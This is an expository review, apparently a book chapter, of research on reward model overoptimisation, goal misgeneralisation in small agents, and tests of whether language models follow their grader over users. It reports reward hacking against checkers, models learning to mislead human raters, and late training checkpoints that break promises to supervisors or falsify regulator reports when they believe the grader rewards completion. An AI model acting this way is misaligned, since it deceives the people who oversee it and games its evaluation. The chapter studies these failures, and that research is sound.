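Researchers can find where a real proxy starts to fail by selecting harder and harder for a reward model's score while tracking quality by a better standard. Human judgment is the obvious standard, but it is slow and expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a cheap replacement, and many later studies copy its design.

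### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion weights from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

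They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, that is, by how far the optimised model's output probabilities had moved from those of the model it started from. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.4 and best-of-1,000 has one of 5.9. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d. They found that the gold score follows

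best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α sets how fast optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain.

For a best-of-n curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is α²/(4β) = 1.25.

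| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt, then falls so slowly that a developer would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from where the last one ended. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. The gain falls to zero by a divergence of about 148. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106, so stopping there requires good estimates of both coefficients.

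Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The two methods also increase KL divergence at very different rates, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both.

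### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation, with β falling smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from the lower β. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

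Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the effect of data more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The height of the peak grew as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted barely better than log M, but far better than M or √M.

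Growth is this slow because M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40 percent. A rule of thumb from the theory is to let the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but did not train any language models against their proxies.

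Fresh data can reduce overoptimisation more than extra data of the old kind, because it trains the proxy on the outputs that optimisation produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, they trained a new proxy on the gold model's judgements of outputs from the latest language model. In the first round, gold scores collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the original language model. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained under every design.

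When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, a model that had already overoptimised did not recover. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gain. But they assumed that each round covers only a small part of the distance, so a developer who overshoots in the first round can't rely on the extra gain.

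*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models as another remedy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with proxies of 70 million weights, averaging the proxies from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million weights, averaging them or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which developers often use to judge it, is a poor guide to where the peak lies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that this accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting language model, and that reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes. A plausible reason is that the held-out pairs usually come from ordinary outputs, while optimisation pushes the language model towards unusual ones.

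### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Removing this proxy does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. All three produced the same hump-shaped curve. When the KL constraint was loose, models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

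The size of the decline varied widely. Models with 1 billion weights began to overoptimise almost at once, while the IPO model with 6.9 billion showed little or no decline. Correcting for the models' tendency to write increasingly long summaries did not remove the hump, so length was not the only flaw they had learned.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of their best-of-n formula. *RePO* (2025) replaced d with a different quantity, the average margin by which the model favours the preferred responses, and the reinforcement learning formula still fitted. A formula with two adjustable constants can fit most smooth curves that rise and then fall, which makes this one useful for summarising data but weakens the case that it describes a specific mechanism.

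### Graders that check answers

The programs that check answers in mathematics and code make mistakes too, and the evidence about how this affects training looks contradictory. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites experiments in which training tolerated noisy checkers with error rates above 10 percent. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites others in which systematic errors delayed learning or caused it to plateau or collapse.

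The difference between random and systematic errors probably explains much of this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models that grade answers against a written list of criteria, and treats each score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise raises a wrong answer's score on one occasion and lowers it on the next, so training has little to reinforce. A bias, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, rewards the same behaviour every time.

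*Wrong the Same Way* provides evidence that the kind of errors a checker makes matters more than their number. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. A checker's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict an overoptimisation curve. Reward hacking increased when models could exploit the same checker error on many prompts. This effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that a trick learned on one prompt could not spread to the others.

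### Human judges

The gold model is itself a proxy, and sometimes a bad one. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", while best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. It used GPT-4o instead of people for the same reasons.

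Experiments that used human judges also found the decline. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked paid labellers to compare human-written summaries with summaries from models optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. When summaries were optimised for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

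In the same project, labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Optimising against a reward model can therefore bring a large benefit if training stops before quality falls.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used crowdworkers both to supply the training comparisons and to judge the results. Reinforcement learning raised a model's win rate against a fixed competitor from 44 to 55 percent, but the win rate fell with further optimisation. When GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowdworkers in both roles, no decline appeared. The decline reappeared when the researchers used a varied pool of simulated judges and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels.

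Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then breaks down sooner. People preferred the model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels to one trained on the noisy simulated ones, which gives this some support. But inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent and their curves still turned down. The lack of a decline with GPT-4's labels may also be partly an artefact of using GPT-4 as the judge, since training would pass on any bias GPT-4 has and its judgements would share that bias.

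Human evaluators can miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward raised both human approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. Training on the correct answers increased accuracy, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A curve of human approval could therefore keep rising while the model got no better at the task. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is this gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

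Human ratings are more useful for forecasting the start of a curve. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. The researchers estimated from 30 percent of the items how human-rated quality would change as selection shifted towards items with high proxy scores, then checked the forecast on the rest. It beat simpler forecasts based only on the correlation between proxy and quality. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 for even best-of-2 sampling.

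### How much of a law this is

These curves are the closest thing in the debate about proxies to a law like Hooke's. They predict a quantity, and an experiment can prove them wrong. Their scope is weaker, because α and β have to be estimated again for each kind of reward model, dataset and training method, so the coefficients for one set-up can't be used to find the peak in another.

The curve's shape is also only partly explained. Choi and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the gain in quality for a small KL divergence K is approximately A√K + BK. Since d is the square root of K, this is Ad + Bd², which matches Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula whenever B is negative. The early part of the curve therefore has this form for almost any proxy, so finding it there is little evidence about neural networks in particular. The theorem does not explain the later decline, because, as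 Choi and colleagues stress, a negative B means that the gains are starting to shrink, not that quality will eventually fall.

Overoptimisation is common and has appeared with human judges as well as synthetic ones, but the decline it causes ranges from a collapse to almost nothing. These results support a weaker claim than the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, which calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that an imperfect proxy need not cause any decline. For example, a reward model that gives every output exactly one point too many still ranks the outputs correctly.

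The curves are evidence about what happens when a process optimises harder for the same proxy. They give much less support to the idea that the gap between proxy and gold scores grows with the ability of the system being trained. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger model started out better and so gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap. The comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may not hold once models can.

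The curves also don't show that a network has learned to pursue the proxy as its own goal. The gold score rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling, as it does under reinforcement learning, even though best-of-n sampling leaves the network's weights unchanged.

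## Experiments on small networks trained with an ambiguous goal

Researchers test what a network has learned to pursue with a design like the maze with the red doors. They choose two goals that earn the same reward in training, train an agent, and then put it in situations where the goals require different actions. If the agent competently pursues the unintended goal, a faulty reward can't explain this, because the reward was correct throughout.

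### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar levels. In that version, the coin was at the far right of every level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

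An agent running through a level will often hit the coin by accident, so success rates need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. They think the small difference probably reflects skill at avoiding obstacles rather than attraction to the coin. Langosco and colleagues' own agents, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

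Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts separately. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, which training uses to adjust the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall. It is hard to say which of these, if either, is the agent's goal.

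### Cheese, keys and yellow lines

The same researchers trained a network to guide a simulated mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another environment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This resembles the human taste for sugar, because in both cases something useful for reaching the goal was scarce in training and plentiful later.

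In a third experiment, researchers trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the mouse to pursue the line's shape rather than its colour, and the training was consistent with either goal.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the experiment and found that a preference for colour over shape did not fully explain their choices. The original set-up had shrunk the images so much that lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. With that fixed, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others the gem, although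 they differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of random events in training.

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that had learned to find the line in the green grid went for the green line, while those that used the red grid, where a green line barely shows up, went for the gem. The choice of grid was arbitrary, and it explained a good part of the variation between agents but not all of it. One of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, a preference none of the others shared.

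A description of an agent's goal can therefore fit its behavior in one test but not in another. Choosing the gem over a red line is consistent both with wanting yellow things and with looking for the line in the green grid, where a red line barely registers. If the alternative is a green line, an agent that wants yellow things should choose the gem, while one that looks for the line in the green grid should choose the line.

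### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

To show that an agent has misgeneralised its goal, researchers have to rule out capability misgeneralisation, such as bumping into walls in a new maze. Langosco and colleagues test this by asking whether the agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing some goal or if it was following a simple fixed rule. If a goal explains the path better and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for an agent that wandered at random when it started somewhere new. The calculation is impractical in anything large. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low reward", which matters for CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin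 still gets it more than half the time.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition that isn't limited to reinforcement learning. It has three conditions, all concerning the new situation:

- The network is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well.
- Its behaviour does not achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

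A network can meet the definition without representing any goal, so meeting it doesn't show whether the network contains a learned objective.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had been trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, but the agent earned rewards only for its own visits. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, repeatedly incurred penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill and did much less damage. Other researchers had built this agent for a different purpose, so it is one of the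 few cases that nobody designed to go wrong.

Misgeneralisation can also be partial. In a grid world with apples, monsters and protective shields, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and pure shield-collecting. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

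The language-model case used Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with questions about the values of exactly two unknowns before the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering. That rule fitted all ten examples, but the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. No reinforcement learning was involved, and the failure was harmless.

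Shah and colleagues give another possible example, which shows how hard it is to diagnose the cause outside toy environments. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the training signal was wrong, as in the boat race. There is no such doubt in CoinRun, because the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

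### Equally accurate classifiers that fail differently

These experiments build on something image recognition researchers had long known, that a network can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In its toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. In a real case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token in the image, and how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

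*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) helps explain when ambiguity in training leads to a proxy, though its evidence is about the ambiguity rather than about goals. It distinguishes two situations. In the first, a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, as when doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, so every well-trained network should use it. In the second, which the paper calls *underspecification*, several rules do equally well and training settles on one of them more or less arbitrarily. The typical sign of underspecification is that networks trained in the same way fail in different ways.

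They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary images, but their performance varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier trained on far more data showed a similar but smaller effect. So did ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease, when D'Amour and colleagues tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers found signs of underspecification in every application they examined, including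 language processing and health records.

If the supposed law is true and training systematically favours proxies, runs that differ only in their random seed should learn the same proxy. This happened in CoinRun, where the result was consistent across seeds, but not with the green line. Where the outcome varies by chance, some runs may learn the intended rule, and developers could select those if they had a test to identify them.

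### What decides which goal wins

Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often during an episode. Work on classifiers supports a similar idea. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts in real images predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more readily available to the network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in the data, which favors shortcuts early in training.

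A head start need not be decisive. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. Leaving out a constant, the cost of a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's prediction errors cost. With little data, a low L matters most, and with plenty of data, a low D does.

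As an invented example, suppose that a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and that the intended rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total (L plus D times the number of examples) up to 2,500 examples, and the intended rule has the lower total after that. More varied data would make the shortcut less accurate. If that raised its D to 0.9, the intended rule would have the lower total after only 1,250 examples.

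But there may be a third rule, which identifies where each example came from and uses whatever predicts the label there, as the pneumonia network did with hospitals. If this rule has L = 11,100 and D = 0, it has the lowest total after 100,000 examples, and the network switches from the intended rule to one that fails at any new hospital. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and networks switched between rules in the predicted order. So collecting more data of the same kind can first remove a shortcut and later produce a subtler one.

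Networks may also learn more than their answers show. Harshay Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained on images pairing an easy digit with a harder picture of a vehicle based their answers entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of what networks learn on this task and found that they do respond to the vehicle.

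*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study so far of agents with goals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly coherent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90 percent of pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Agents trained in two stages were still somewhat drawn to features of the first target after the second stage.

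Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, and features that the network learns easily get a larger share of the increase. In a simplified version, each feature's share is proportional to the square of how easily the network learns it.

If shape is twice as easy to learn as colour and the fixed level is 5, training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a red ring about 95 percent of the time. If it is then trained on a red ring, "red" already supplies 1 of the 5. Training adds the remaining 4, with 3.2 going to "ring" and 0.8 to "red", which brings "red" to 1.8. "Cross" still has a value of 4, so the agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though rings were the more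 recent target.

The full model, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. This suggests that the proxy a network learns may be predictable. Brown and Young used one architecture, one kind of maze and a single seed per agent, so the ranking of shape over colour may not hold elsewhere.

### How much varied data is enough

Adding training situations in which the two goals conflict, the remedy for the red doors, also worked well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

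CoinRun is a favourable case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of conflicting levels in three mazes. When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training went wrong until about 10 percent of levels had it elsewhere. A version of the keys and chests also needed about 10 percent conflicting levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 percent of levels with it elsewhere was enough.

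A theorem in the same paper shows why including a small share of levels that separate the goals may not be enough. If each level is worth at most 1 point and 1 percent of levels separate the goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce such an agent, though the theorem does not show that it will. In the dish maze, training for much longer against a correct reward made the agents slightly more robust.

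The researchers' remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner, for example, gets more levels with the cheese somewhere else. When the proxy and the intended goal conflicted in 1 percent of levels, every version of this method fixed the problem in the corner maze. The strongest version, which was given the best achievable reward, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 had such a conflict. But in keys and chests, one version that had to estimate this reward did worse than ordinary training. The method also can't find a conflict that doesn't appear in any of the available levels.

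Armstrong and colleagues, who were testing a company's proprietary algorithm, asked a person to choose the agent's goal. The agent first explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved and there was no reward, and it identified two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, the agent got it in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without human input got the coin in 65.42 percent.

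All of these remedies require a person or system to judge correctly when the intended goal and the proxy conflict. This is easy when the intended goal is to reach a coin or a piece of cheese, but much harder when the proxy is to get the grader's approval.

### From chosen examples to ordinary training

CoinRun became the standard illustration because it shows the failure so clearly, which it does because the researchers arranged it. They picked a proxy that was easy to learn, made it match the reward in training, and then deliberately broke the match. A success rate from such an experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. Shah and colleagues concede this about many of their own examples and call for work on how likely the failure is in practice.

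The usual reply is that ordinary training is ambiguous too, in ways nobody has noticed. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what the user prefers" would have fitted the training data equally well. Many such features stay the same throughout any training run, from the absence of a major war to the price of clean water, and no one can vary them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues that training and deployment inevitably differ, so failures of this kind are "not unlikely".

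I think the reply is right about ambiguity but concludes too quickly that it leads to failure. D'Amour and colleagues support the first part, having found hidden ambiguity in systems built for real use. But a feature that stayed fixed in training does harm only if the network depends on it and that dependence matters when the feature changes. Gopher, for example, had been shown only two unknowns but still handled one and three. Even a low failure rate per feature could be a problem, though. If training holds 1,000 features fixed and a network wrongly depends on 1 percent of them, a change in the world could cause trouble in ten ways, some of them perhaps as bad as following the wrong bot.

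Shah and colleagues suggest varying features that stayed fixed during training and counting how many lead the agent to pursue a wrong goal. Brown and Young's 276 object pairs come closest to such a count, but when neither object in a maze was the target, there is no intended choice for the agent to make. A proper count would need a realistic task and a list of fixed features that weren't chosen because they tend to cause problems. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what the agent should do when each feature changes.

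## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader or the user

Researchers could find out what the CoinRun agents had learned just by moving the coin. A language model that follows its grader is harder to detect because, whenever the grader is right, it behaves like a model that follows the user. If researchers build a situation where the grader and the user conflict, a capable model may recognise it as a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want.

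Models sometimes write that they are trying to please a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number but also shown stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But the researchers picked their examples by hand. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or write at length about graders and then do something unrelated.

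### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report a more systematic test by the same team. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Their method, *Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning*, works as follows:

1. The researchers choose two options that are equally good, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. A *list comprehension* does it in one expression, and a *for-loop* adds the items one at a time.
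2. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which some other authority, such as users, prefers loops.
3. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The researchers then train a copy of the model they are testing on both sets.
4. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
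5. They give both copies coding tasks that mention neither preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they had described AI models using comprehensions, a copy might simply have imitated those models.

The result is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of a copy's answers that have feature f, here comprehensions. G is the grader and D is the other authority. The subscripts show which of them wants f and which wants the opposite, ¬f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

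When Højmark and colleagues average over several tasks, they convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can move only slightly further toward that limit. A rise from 50 to 59 percent adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.4.

Planting a single belief in a model would not show whom it is trying to please. A model that learns only that its grader rewards comprehensions, and then starts using them, might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and switched to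 comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities all changed by roughly the same amount, whichever authority the documents described. Telling the model that two authorities have conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity, provided that the model considers both.

### A rise over one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a comparison because it has little relevance to a coding model.

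Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over users, the leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. For each comparison, the estimated probability of growth rounded to 100 percent. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so a general increase in responsiveness to authority does not fully explain the result.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but on a set of longer programming exercises the probability that it had grown was only 66 percent. On coding tasks that also posed an ethical dilemma, the probability was 17 percent, so the gap there probably shrank. Ten of the 14 tasks embedded the coding in a scenario about AI safety, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, though the researchers looked only at the style of the code. In 20 of the 30 comparisons between the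 grader and another authority on those tasks, the probability of growth was above 95 percent.

The near-certainty of the average also accounts only for the limited number of answers sampled from each copy. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and another copy might have behaved differently. When Højmark and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller model on different samples of documents, the rates varied by up to 6 percentage points. Any two of those samples shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so samples with no documents in common might have produced more variation. More importantly, all four checkpoints come from the same training run. Another run, with different tasks and graders, might show a steeper rise or none.

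Even so, this is more direct evidence about proxies than the overoptimisation curves, because the grader gap measures whether the model's choices depend on what it expects its grader to favour. That dependence increased in this run.

### Keeping a promise

Using a for-loop to please a grader harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards task completion by any means and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped these priorities. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

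| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In the second condition it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, but the documents in that condition described a leadership that wanted the task finished, so the model was still following the grader. Someone who tested only that copy would have greatly overestimated its honesty.

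The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted completion changed its behavior little. The opposite belief had a large effect, making a model that usually broke its promise keep it. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after seeing either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty so much.

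In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues again found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, in which a constraint gets in the way of a task, so they don't show how far the effect extends to situations that look different.

### Models whose loyalties the researchers knew

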